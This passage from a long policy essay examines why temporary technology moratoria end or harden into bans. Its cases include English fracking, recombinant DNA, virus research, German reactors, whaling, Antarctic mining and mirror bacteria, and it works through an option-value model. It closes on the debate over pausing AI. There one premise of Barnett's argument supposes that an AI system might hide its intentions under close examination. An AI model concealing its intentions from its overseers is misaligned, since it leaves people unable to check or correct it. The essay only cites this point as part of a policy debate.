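The moratorium only partly explains why so little fracking took place in England. Fracking was legal there for almost seven years between the first and second halts, but according to e-mc2.gr's *What is fracking and why is it controversial?*, Cuadrilla was the only company that received consent to start in that time. Companies in Pennsylvania drilled thousands of wells in the same period. Local opposition and planning disputes slowed the companies in England, and the tremor limit repeatedly interrupted Cuadrilla's work.

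Geology probably mattered more. England's shale has many faults, which makes tremors more likely and gas harder to extract. A 2019 study led by the University of Nottingham estimated that the main formation held less than ten years' worth of gas at current British demand, far less than earlier estimates had implied. Chris Cornelius, the geologist who founded Cuadrilla, said in 2022 that fracking would not work in Britain at any meaningful scale.

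Crown ownership of oil and gas also weakened support for drilling in Britain. An American who owns mineral rights can earn royalties from a well, which is why the Woodwards are suing. People living near a British well experienced the noise and tremors but received little of the money. Companies offered communities £100,000 per exploration site and 1% of revenue, but these offers did not create a large group that wanted fracking.

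Supporters of fracking have one strong reply, that hardly anyone has tested the resource. Richard Tice of the Reform UK party told Parliament in September 2026 that companies had invested more than £200 million, which he took as proof that they believed the reserves were considerable. If the companies are wrong, their shareholders will lose the money, and it is not obvious why ministers should protect them from that. Domestic gas could also replace imports of liquefied gas, which takes extra energy to chill and ship.

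Defenders of a permanent ban mainly cite climate change. New fields would take years to develop, and the UK has committed to reach net zero emissions by 2050. Defenders can also claim democratic support. Fracking is among the least popular sources of energy in Britain, and even some Reform-led councils are reluctant to host it, according to *Energy issues in King's Speech* (2026), a comment from the energy and climate think tank ECIU.

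Evidence about tremors explains the timing of the 2011 and 2019 halts, and high gas prices explain the brief reversal in 2022. Politics best explains why the government now wants to make the halt permanent. The UK government (2026) still bases the moratorium on concerns about predicting and managing tremors, but it defends ending licensing mainly on climate and energy grounds, which no seismic study could overturn. As in Switzerland, the restriction has continued under a different justification.

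The new reason should be examined separately, but this has not been fully done for shale gas. The Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser, must assess every five years how onshore petroleum would affect Britain's climate targets. In January 2026 it concentrated on existing conventional production, partly because the moratorium was still in force, as its chair explained in *Nigel Topping CMG to the Secretary of State for DESNZ* (Topping, 2026).

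## Moratoria that ended, and how common permanence is

The fracking halts in New York and England are easy to study because they lasted long enough to produce lawsuits, election promises and new laws. A pause that ends quietly after a few months attracts much less attention. Lists of well-known moratoria therefore tend to overrepresent those that became permanent, and can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

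### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Suppose governments adopted 200 technology moratoria, of which 20 became permanent and 180 ended. If writers remember 80% of the permanent ones but only 5% of the others, their lists will contain 16 permanent moratoria and 9 that ended. Readers of those lists would conclude that 64% of moratoria become permanent, when the true figure is 10%.

If writers are *r* times as likely to remember a permanent moratorium as one that ended, the odds of permanence in their list are *r* times the true odds. In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9 and *r* is 16, so the odds in the list are 16 to 9. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for real moratoria. It could even be below 1 in some fields, since biologists still celebrate a pause on genetic engineering experiments that ended in 1975.

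Counting only the restrictions in force today creates a different bias, because it overrepresents long ones. If a country adopts ten one-year moratoria and one fifty-year moratorium every year, then after fifty years it will have 10 short ones and 50 long ones in force. Long moratoria would make up 83% of those in force but only 9% of those adopted.

The research group AI Impacts has collected cases of restraint, but not in a way that would let anyone calculate a rate. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists technologies that someone seemingly had a large incentive to pursue but did not. By October 2023 the group had investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It named eleven more as plausible cases, including airships, nanotechnology and fracking.

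The list includes only technologies that somebody held back from, so it leaves out those that people paused and then resumed. Many of the entries were never moratoria. The list is better suited to studying when concern about harm to others can overcome a large incentive, which is the question in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. Even for that question, the lessons that Korzekwa (2023) draws from the three case studies in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* would be stronger with some cases in which concern did not overcome the incentive.

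A better way to measure how often moratoria become permanent is to list every moratorium adopted in some period before looking at how each one turned out. Bommarito's inventory of local American moratoria comes close to this, but about three-quarters of those that had taken effect were still in force in April 2026. The share that become permanent could therefore still be anywhere from close to zero to above three-quarters.

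### The recombinant DNA pause

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut and join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Some biologists worried that an altered strain might escape and spread.

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. It was voluntary, but everyone observed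 it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

"Better evaluated" is a vague condition, but the eleven signers planned how to meet it. They called for an international meeting early the following year and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, to set up a committee that would test the hazards and write guidelines. The scientists who wanted to resume the experiments could therefore do much of the work needed to end the pause.

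About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the scientists agreed most of the work should go ahead, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. They continued to defer a few kinds of experiment, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins.

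On June 23, 1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines based on these principles. The lowest level of containment was ordinary good laboratory practice, and the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving. Some experiments also had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

Containing bacteria in laboratories let research resume before anyone knew how dangerous it was. New York's health department, by contrast, wanted enough evidence about the overall risk of fracking before any drilling started. The approaches differed partly because drilling has to take place where the gas is, so it can't be confined to a laboratory as research on bacteria can.

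The rules still slowed the search for evidence. Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar scheme "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". But enough work continued for scientists to gain experience. None of the experiments with *E. coli* had caused harm by January 1979, when NIH relaxed the rules for them.

LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, estimated in the foreword to the same memoir that the pause and the guidelines together delayed research by at most two or three years. He thought the main problem between 1976 and 1978 was the lack of a clear process for revising the guidelines, which made proposed changes look almost like violations.

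The restrictions might have lasted much longer if Congress had written them into law. Members introduced twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979, but they disagreed about how strict to be and passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fredrickson had preferred guidelines partly because NIH could revise them more easily than regulations. Relaxing a statute would have required the House, the Senate and the president to agree.

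Critics such as the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH should not regulate research it also funded. This is a fair concern about any pause imposed by people who want it to end. In this case, three decades of recombinant DNA research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic disease, which supports the decision to lift the pause.

The guidelines have lasted much longer than the pause. NIH did not propose a replacement until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026), just over fifty years after it first issued them.

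### A city that set its own rules

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed a second pause just after the NIH guidelines appeared. In July 1976 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also appointed a board of citizens to examine the research. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports.

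On February 7, 1977, the council let the research continue under safety rules that the board had proposed. The Economist's *One city’s concern* called the decision all the more striking because the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was a longstanding opponent of the universities. The moratorium had run only about four months past its term, and the board, whose members were not geneticists, had reviewed the work during the moratorium.

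### Virus research: a pause that ended and a ban that followed

In 2011 two laboratories submitted papers describing how they had altered bird flu viruses to infect mammals. Flu researchers announced a voluntary moratorium in January 2012, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for about a year.

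The US government imposed its own pause on October 17, 2014, after safety lapses at laboratories earlier that year. It stopped funding experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more likely to spread among them through the air. Such work is one kind of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Agencies could exempt a project if it was urgently needed for public health or national security.

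The pause was to last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" produced a new policy, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The government's biosecurity advisers recommended ending it once officials had a system for reviewing risky projects. The health department followed that advice and resumed funding in December 2017 (*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). The government was able to meet its own condition, but doing so took 38 months.

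Restrictions returned in 2025, after the dispute over the origin of Covid-19 had made gain-of-function research far more controversial. A stricter review policy was due to take effect on May 6, but on May 5 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH ended support for some foreign projects and suspended the rest of its funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was in place.

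The science office missed its September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The new policy appeared on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides the suspended work into two categories:

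- **Dangerous research** aims to produce one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an organism more contagious or resistant to treatment. The government will no longer fund this research.
- **Potentially dangerous research** could produce one of the same outcomes. Agencies may fund it if an independent board finds that it does not belong in the prohibited category.

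A suspension became an open-ended ban for the prohibited category in a little over fourteen months. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but the ban continues if they change nothing, and no finding would end it automatically. The ban covers far more organisms than the 2014 pause did, though it applies only to federally funded research and does not prohibit purely computational work.

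The policy was a new decision with stated reasons, not a ban left in place through neglect. Its drafters concluded that the possible benefits of such work do not outweigh the risks. The American Society for Microbiology replied that its research categories are so broad that stopping the work would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

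NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed potentially dangerous projects as paused in September 2026. They can resume only after agencies publish instructions and set up the review board. One passage of NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies until mid-November to publish the instructions, but another gives them until January 2027.

Anyone who classified the virus pause in 2018 would have called it a success for temporary moratoria, but by 2026 the period after it ended might look like a brief gap in a longer restriction.

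### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany turned a temporary halt into a ban within months. Days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut for three months while experts reviewed safety. None restarted, and that summer parliament passed a law closing them for good and phasing out the remaining nine by the end of 2022.

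The three-month moratorium was only part of the reason Germany decided in 2011 to phase out nuclear power. A 2002 law had already scheduled the end of nuclear power, and Merkel's coalition had postponed the closures only in 2010. The 2011 law therefore largely restored an older policy that many Germans had never wanted to abandon. The Greens also won control of the state of Baden-Württemberg during the moratorium, which showed the government how unpopular reactors had become.

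The halt became an open-ended ban, but it does not meet the stricter test for hardening, because parliament made a fresh decision. Before the vote, the government received reports from a reactor safety commission and from an ethics commission, which recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Critics can still argue that three months after a disaster was a bad time to decide.

During the energy crisis of 2022, Parliament let the last three reactors run three and a half months past the law's deadline, and they closed in April 2023. Their owners had spent a decade preparing to close them and had not ordered new fuel, so a long extension would have been difficult even if more politicians had wanted one.

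### What might predict the outcome

The table compares fourteen halts, seven that ended and seven that have lasted or become law. "Organized users" means groups that wanted the activity to resume and could press for it. A "shock" is a sudden event that increased the disadvantages of waiting.

| Halt, and who imposed it | Could they end it alone? | Did research continue? | Organized users? | Shock? | Outcome |
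|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 (scientists) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Ended 1975 |
| Cambridge DNA research, 1976 (city council) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Ended 1977 |
| US reactor licenses, 1979 (NRC) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ended 1980 |
| Offshore drilling, 1982 (Congress) | No | Not at issue | Yes | Oil price | Ended 2008 |
| GM crop approvals, 1998 (EU governments) | Only jointly | Partly | Yes | No | Ended 2004 |
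| HPV vaccine recommendation, 2013 (Japanese ministry) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ended 2022 |
| Virus research funding, 2014 (US government) | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | No | Ended 2017, wider restriction in 2025 |
| Overland supersonic flight, 1973 (FAA) | Yes | Partly | Few | No | In force, repeal proposed |
| California reactors, 1976 (legislature) | No | Yes | Few | No | In force |
| Swiss GM crops, 2005 (voters, then parliament) | Yes | Yes | Few | No | Extended to 2030 |
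| New York fracking, 2008 (governor) | Yes, until 2020 | Yes, elsewhere | Yes | No | Banned by law |
| German reactors, 2011 (federal government) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gas shortage | Banned by law |
| Embryo editing, 2015 (Congress) | No | Partly | Few | No | In force |
| English fracking, 2019 (ministers) | Yes | Mostly not | Few | Gas price | In force, ban proposed |

The body that imposed the halt could end it alone in five of the seven cases that ended and in five of the seven that lasted, so this power does not distinguish the two groups. It may affect speed, since the two halts that needed wider agreement to end took about five and 26 years, while three of the other five ended within a year and a half. But Japan's health ministry could end its halt alone and still took almost nine years.

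Whether research continues during a moratorium does not clearly predict whether the moratorium will end. Swiss scientists finished their program, but parliament kept the moratorium. The American virus pause ended even though most of the affected experiments had stopped. Reviews can also precede either outcome. The citizens' board in Cambridge recommended letting research resume, while the reviews in New York and Germany came before bans.

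The effect of shocks is harder to judge because a restriction that lasts 26 years is more likely to coincide with an oil crisis than one that lasts seven months. High energy prices helped end the American drilling ban, but they led to only a five-week break in the English fracking moratorium and barely delayed the German closures.

Legislatures seem to matter more. Of the seven halts that ended, only the drilling ban was in a statute, whereas five of the seven that lasted are now in statutes or began in them. But this comparison is partly circular, because passing a law is one way a temporary halt becomes permanent. It cannot show whether New York's ban would have ended if the legislature had left it to the governor.

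The clearest difference between the moratoria that ended and those that lasted is organized users, who were present in all seven that ended and two of the seven that lasted. If organized users made no difference, all five moratoria without them would have lasted by chance only about 1% of the time (21 of 2,002 possible arrangements).

That figure overstates the evidence. Whoever judges a group's level of organization already knows the outcome, and some of the judgments are close. For example, aircraft makers lobbied for supersonic flight, and several companies pressed for fracking in England. Counting both as organized users raises the 1% to about 10%. Organized users also stand out partly because they are the best of five features, and comparing five makes it more likely that one will look impressive by chance.

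The absence of organized users may also be partly a result of a ban, if the ban starts before a technology is in use, as with GM crops in Europe. Biologists in 1974 already had laboratories, and American utilities in 1979 had nearly finished reactors, so the moratoria took away something they already had. This explanation has limits, since Germany's utilities owned working reactors and still had to close them.

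The even split between halts that ended and halts that lasted is almost no evidence of how common permanence is, because writers may be more likely to document one kind than the other. If they are equally likely to document both, half of all moratoria become permanent. If they are three times as likely to document one that lasts, the true share is 25%, and if they are sixteen times as likely, it is about 6%. It is impossible to tell from these cases which figure is closest.

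## When a permanent ban is right, and how to weigh the risk of one

A temporary halt that becomes permanent can be the right outcome. During the halt, people may find that they do not need the activity or that something else works as well. A halt can also keep companies from building an industry that would later fight any restriction, which gives governments time to agree on a lasting rule.

However, the lack of an industry also makes a halt more likely to last when it should not. In the comparison of fourteen halts, all five without organized users have lasted. People who fear a technology therefore have a reason to restrict it early, while those who want it have a reason to resist even a short pause.

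### Four criteria for a lasting ban

A permanent ban is easier to justify if it meets these criteria:

1. The original reason for it still holds.
2. The people who could lift it reconsider it on current evidence.
3. Substitutes provide most of what the activity would have provided.
4. A mistaken ban is easier to undo than a mistaken release.

The earlier test for hardening is whether anyone has made a fresh decision to keep a restraint. The criteria here also cover whether that decision is a good one. A ban need not meet all four, since a ban may be right for a sufficiently dangerous product even if nothing can replace it. Governments can also adopt a new reason for an old ban, as the British government has done with fracking, but the new reason must then justify the ban on its own.

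The costs of a policy can be irreversible, as OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis points out. Japan's health ministry could restore its recommendation of the HPV vaccine, but that could not protect women who had already caught the virus. People often take the fourth criterion for granted because a legislature can repeal a law, whereas a pollutant can't be recalled once it is released.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

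The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Their moratorium was informal, and the talks stalled over inspections. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated the size of its arsenal, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. That month President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect without inspections. Moscow rejected the proposal, saying it would accept only a complete ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. On August 5, 1963, however, it signed a very similar treaty, which banned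 tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space but allowed them underground.

This history only weakly supports the idea that an early pause makes a lasting rule possible. Negotiators did not reach agreement during the moratorium, which lasted almost three years. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* attributes the eventual treaty to public alarm about fallout from the tests that followed the moratorium. The collapse of the pause may therefore have contributed to the treaty as much as the pause itself.

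Leaving underground tests out of the ban also helped, because they were the hardest to verify and gave weapons designers a substitute for most of what they had done in the open air. The National Security Archive (2003) describes how pressure to keep testing, including from Americans who wanted small battlefield weapons, helped end the moratorium and shape the treaty. The treaty dealt with fallout but did little to slow the arms race, which Kennedy had hoped a test ban would begin to do.

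The treaty meets most of the criteria when judged as a rule about fallout. Fallout is still harmful, and nobody can collect radioactive dust once it has spread, but a country that regretted the ban could leave on three months' notice.

### Mining in Antarctica

Antarctica is a better example of early restraint leading to a lasting rule. In 1977 the countries that govern the continent under the Antarctic Treaty agreed to discourage mineral exploration while they worked out rules for it. By 1988 they had written a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. France and Australia then decided not to sign, so the convention could not take effect.

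In 1991 the same group of countries adopted the Madrid Protocol, which prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. It came into force in January 1998. A restraint that was supposed to last until there were rules for mining had become an open-ended ban, but governments chose the ban in a new decision, when a finished alternative was available. No company had to close a mine, because there were none. Countries also gave up little, because mining in Antarctica would have been extremely expensive and the same minerals exist elsewhere.

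The Antarctic mining ban has no time limit, according to the Australian Antarctic Program, which calls the belief that it expires in 2048 a common misconception. Until 2048, changing the ban requires the unanimous agreement of the treaty's voting members. After that, any one of them can call a review conference, according to *The Antarctic Treaty*, a guide from ASOC, a coalition of conservation groups. Even then, the protocol keeps the ban in force unless binding rules for mining have replaced it.

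The members reaffirmed the ban in 2016 and 2023. This is only partial evidence that they have reconsidered it, because declaring support for a ban is easier than studying whether it is still worth having. Some may also want to keep the option of extracting resources later. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* reports that Russia, China and Belarus have spoken publicly of a "future" interest in Antarctic resources, and the Daily Maverick (2024) has mapped seismic surveys that Russia has carried out since the ban took effect. A seabed survey can serve geology and oil exploration equally well, so the exception for research is hard to police.

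The requirement for unanimity makes a mistaken ban on Antarctic mining hard to repeal. But the minerals will still be there if a later generation needs them, whereas damage to the ice-free ground where most Antarctic plants grow could last for centuries.

### The whaling review that changed nothing

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that regulates whaling, voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1986 season. In its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the commission promised a comprehensive assessment of the decision's effects "by 1990 at the latest" and said it would then consider setting other limits.

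Members of the International Whaling Commission voted to pause whaling for different reasons. According to the commission's *The 'moratorium'*, they could not agree on safe catches because the data on whale numbers were too uncertain, but they also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Better counts could settle only the first disagreement.

The commission's scientists later developed a cautious method of calculating catches from uncertain data. The commission accepted it in 1994 but would not use it until members also agreed on inspections and enforcement, which they never did. Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, had worried about something like this. Animal People's *Whales for missiles* quotes a transcript of her 1993 meeting with the American vice president, Al Gore, in which she said Norway could not help write such a scheme if opponents would then use "legal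 loopholes" to keep the moratorium. Gore promised to negotiate in good faith.

The review clause required the commission to study the moratorium but not to vote on whether to keep it. Any new catch limit needed a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the votes could keep the limit at zero indefinitely. Members could have avoided this by making the zero limits expire in 1990 unless the commission renewed them, though some of the 25 members that voted for the moratorium might then have refused to support it.

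Whaling countries got around the ban. Norway, which was exempt because it had formally objected, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan announced in December 2018 that it was leaving the commission. In July 2019 it resumed commercial hunting in its own waters and stopped hunting in the Southern Hemisphere, where it had been killing whales under an exception for research.

The moratorium meets the criteria for some whales but not for others. Blue whales are still far below their original numbers, so the concern about stocks applies to them, and extinction would be permanent. Minke whales are smaller and more numerous, and for some populations uncertain counts are a much weaker reason for the moratorium. Allowing a small catch from a large population is also easy to reverse, because the commission could set the limit back to zero the next year.

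Defenders of the moratorium can reply that whales suffer when hunters kill them and that hardly anyone needs whale meat. This is a serious ethical argument for permanently banning all whaling. But the commission's members were already divided over the ethics of whaling in 1982, and the commission has never amended the moratorium to give this argument as its reason.

### Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet

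Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium and that the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment.

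Some of the scientists who signed the warning about mirror life had earlier hoped to create it. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the book *Regenesis*, by Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church, proposed mirror life as a safe system for experiments because it would not interact with other living things. Church later signed the warning, in which this lack of interaction is the main danger.

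According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the signers said that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Their proposal therefore includes a condition for lifting the restraint, unlike the American rider against heritable embryo editing.

Ireland (2026) reported in *Danger in the mirror* that no formal moratorium existed in February 2026, although UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a global one and several American funders had said they would not pay for the work. Two of the signers wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In November, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to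 30 years.

Supporters' main argument for acting so early is that nobody has much to lose yet. The bioengineer Drew Endy told Stanford (2024) that an attempt to make mirror bacteria would cost about $500 million, and that it was a good time to discuss it because no one had organized one. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which the United States had already used before governments began to negotiate limits. By then the weapons also gave their owners a strategic advantage, whereas mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits.

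Substitutes for mirror bacteria probably exist too. Their main proposed use is mass-producing mirror proteins and other mirror molecules, which could serve as longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can already make such molecules without a living cell, and WHO thinks that improved chemical methods could supply enough for medical needs. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) applied criteria they had developed for risky virus research and concluded that mirror molecules are worth pursuing but that the risks of mirror organisms "currently" far outweigh the benefits.

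They also give reasons to doubt the worst predictions. The bacterium that causes anthrax is coated in right-handed amino acids, and a vaccine made from this material produced antibodies against it. Immune systems may therefore have some defense against mirror organisms, though perhaps not enough. Scientists have also never managed to grow most of the world's microbes, so they cannot entirely rule out that some mirror life already exists and the rest of nature copes with it.

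The condition for lifting the restraint may be impossible to meet in full. MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026), in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, quote the record of a British expert meeting: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". This is evidence starvation, and supporters of the restraint should admit it. But researchers can still gather some evidence safely. Ireland describes planned experiments that would test whether immune systems and antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, without bringing anyone closer to building one.

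Scientists disagree more about related work. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins, could make useful drugs cheaper to produce without any living cell. It would also remove one of the largest obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticizes the discussion so far for concentrating on the dangers. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the science diplomacy foundation GESDA, argued for narrow red lines instead of a sweeping framework at a panel the foundation hosted (*Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). A ban that covered ribosomes would give up more benefits than one that covered only organisms, and some drug developers would probably oppose it.

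| Ban | Does the original reason hold? | Do decision-makers reconsider it? | Are there substitutes? | Is a mistaken ban easier to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests above ground | Yes | No regular review | Underground tests | Yes |
| Antarctic mining | Yes | Reaffirmed, with little sign of new study | Minerals from elsewhere | Yes, though repeal is difficult |
| Commercial whaling | For some species | Studied, but no new limits | Other food | Only for depleted species |
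| Mirror bacteria | Yes, though partly untested | Research under way | Chemical synthesis | Yes |

### Option value

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, studied the benefit of waiting in decisions such as whether to develop a wild valley. A government that preserves the valley can still dam it later, but it cannot restore the valley after damming it. If the government may soon learn how much people value the wilderness, waiting can be right even when building looks worthwhile on today's evidence.

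The extra value of waiting is called option value, or quasi-option value in Arrow and Fisher's version. It depends on uncertainty about the outcome, a decision that cannot be reversed, and a chance to learn more before making it. Without that chance to learn, people gain nothing by keeping the choice open, though they may still decide that the risk is too great.

Supporters of a pause often use this argument, but it depends on the government still being able to choose to build later. If a pause is likely to become permanent, it may close off that option while protecting another.

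### How likely can hardening be before a pause is a mistake?

Suppose a technology brings society a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a harm of 300 if it is dangerous. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and its release is irreversible. The expected value of releasing it now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60.

A pause would reveal whether the technology is safe, but the delay would reduce the value of everything that follows by 10%. Society gets 90 if the technology proves safe and 0 if it proves dangerous and is dropped. The pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, which is 21 more than going ahead.

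Suppose the pause becomes permanent with probability *h*, and a permanent ban is worth 0 even if the technology is safe. The pause is then worth 81(1 − *h*), which is more than the 60 from going ahead only if *h* is below about 0.26. If the chance of danger is 20%, going ahead is worth 20 and pausing is worth 72(1 − *h*), so the limit on *h* rises to about 0.72.

| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Value of going ahead | Value of a pause that never hardens | Pausing is better if the chance of hardening is below |
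|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 88 | 87.3 | Never better |
| 5% | 80 | 85.5 | 6% |
| 10% | 60 | 81 | 26% |
| 20% | 20 | 72 | 72% |
| 25% | 0 | 67.5 | 100% |

The highest chance of permanence at which a pause is still the better choice rises quickly with the estimated danger. The fourteen halts were consistent with anything from about 6% to 50% of moratoria becoming permanent, depending on how much more often writers document the ones that last. If the chance of danger is 20%, pausing is better throughout that range. At 5%, going ahead is better in nearly all of it. At 10%, the answer depends on how often moratoria become permanent, which nobody knows.

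Two definitions of option value give different numbers here. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how they are related. Arrow and Fisher's definition measures what learning adds once society has decided to wait. Waiting without learning anything and then going ahead would be worth 54, which is 10% less than the 60 from acting now, so learning adds 27. The definition that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment compares waiting with acting now, which gives 21. Someone deciding whether to pause should use 21, because the larger figure leaves out the loss of 6 from the delay.

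### What the example leaves out

Real pauses are rarely certain to settle the question. Suppose research succeeds only half the time, and society goes ahead anyway when it fails. A pause that stays temporary is then worth 67.5, the average of 81 if research succeeds and 54 if it fails. The highest acceptable chance that the pause becomes permanent falls from 26% to 11%. If research has less than about a 22% chance of success, pausing is worse than going ahead even if the pause never becomes permanent.

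A moratorium is also more likely to become permanent when research fails. New York's health department, for example, recommended against fracking because the evidence was still incomplete. If every failure to find an answer led to a permanent ban, a pause with a 50% chance of finding one would be worth only 40.5. A government that imposes a moratorium without paying for research may therefore, in effect, be choosing a permanent ban.

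But few hardened bans last forever. The American offshore drilling ban ended after 26 years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a technology worth 100 today is worth about 28 if people have to wait that long. Valuing a safe technology at 28 instead of 0 when its pause hardens raises the limit from 26% to about 38%.

The example also allows only a complete release or a complete halt. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about option value change when partial development is possible. We may learn more from a small trial than from a total halt, and if a partial ban becomes permanent, some of the benefits remain. For instance, the IWC could have allowed small catches from the largest whale populations. Mirror bacteria are different because they reproduce, so even a small release could become a large one.

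A pause can also end before anyone has an answer, as the nuclear test moratorium did. In the example with a 10% chance of danger, this leaves 54, which is worse than going ahead at once because society has waited and learned nothing. When the possible harm is catastrophic, a pause ending early matters far more than one hardening into a permanent ban.

Suppose the harm is 30,000 instead of 300, with the same 10% chance of danger. A pause that lasts until the answer arrives is still worth 81, but one that breaks early and leads to release is worth −2,619. A permanent ban is worth 0, so it is better than a pause that has more than a 3% chance of breaking early. This assumes that the permanent ban would hold, and Japan's departure from the IWC gives some reason to doubt that. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 30,000, and anyone can justify a ban by imagining a large enough disaster.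 The case for a lasting ban on mirror bacteria is stronger because the benefits are small and biologists have described in detail how the harm could happen.

Finally, adding up gains and losses hides who gains and who loses. Suppose the gain of 100 would go to a company's shareholders and the harm of 300 would fall on people living near its factory. With a 10% chance of danger, going ahead is worth 90 to the shareholders and −30 to the neighbors. A pause that never becomes permanent is worth 81 to the shareholders and 0 to the neighbors. A permanent ban is worth 0 to both.

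The neighbors therefore gain from any pause, even one certain to become permanent, while the shareholders lose from every pause. Better estimates of *h* would not make them agree, but the company could offer to insure the neighbors against harm, or the neighbors could accept a firm end date in return for a pause. Such bargains are harder when the groups live far apart. A ban on whaling has little effect in countries that gave it up long ago but takes work away from a few coastal towns in Norway and Japan. WHO warns that mirror bacteria could do disproportionate harm in poorer countries, which have few of the laboratories that might one day build them.

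## What the cases imply for pausing AI and other irreversible choices

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The companies carried on. That autumn a group of researchers and activists debated pausing AI. None of them would defend a six-month pause, according to Scott Alexander's summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Pause For Thought* (2023). Most thought such a short pause would achieve little. The researcher Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might last far longer than its supporters intended.

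### Barnett's argument

Barnett's argument has four premises:

1. Moratoria on technologies tend either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans.
2. Nobody can strictly prove that a new AI system is safe, because it might hide its intentions even under close examination.
3. Chips keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance very suddenly once companies were free to use them. The longer the pause, the more dangerous it would look to end it.
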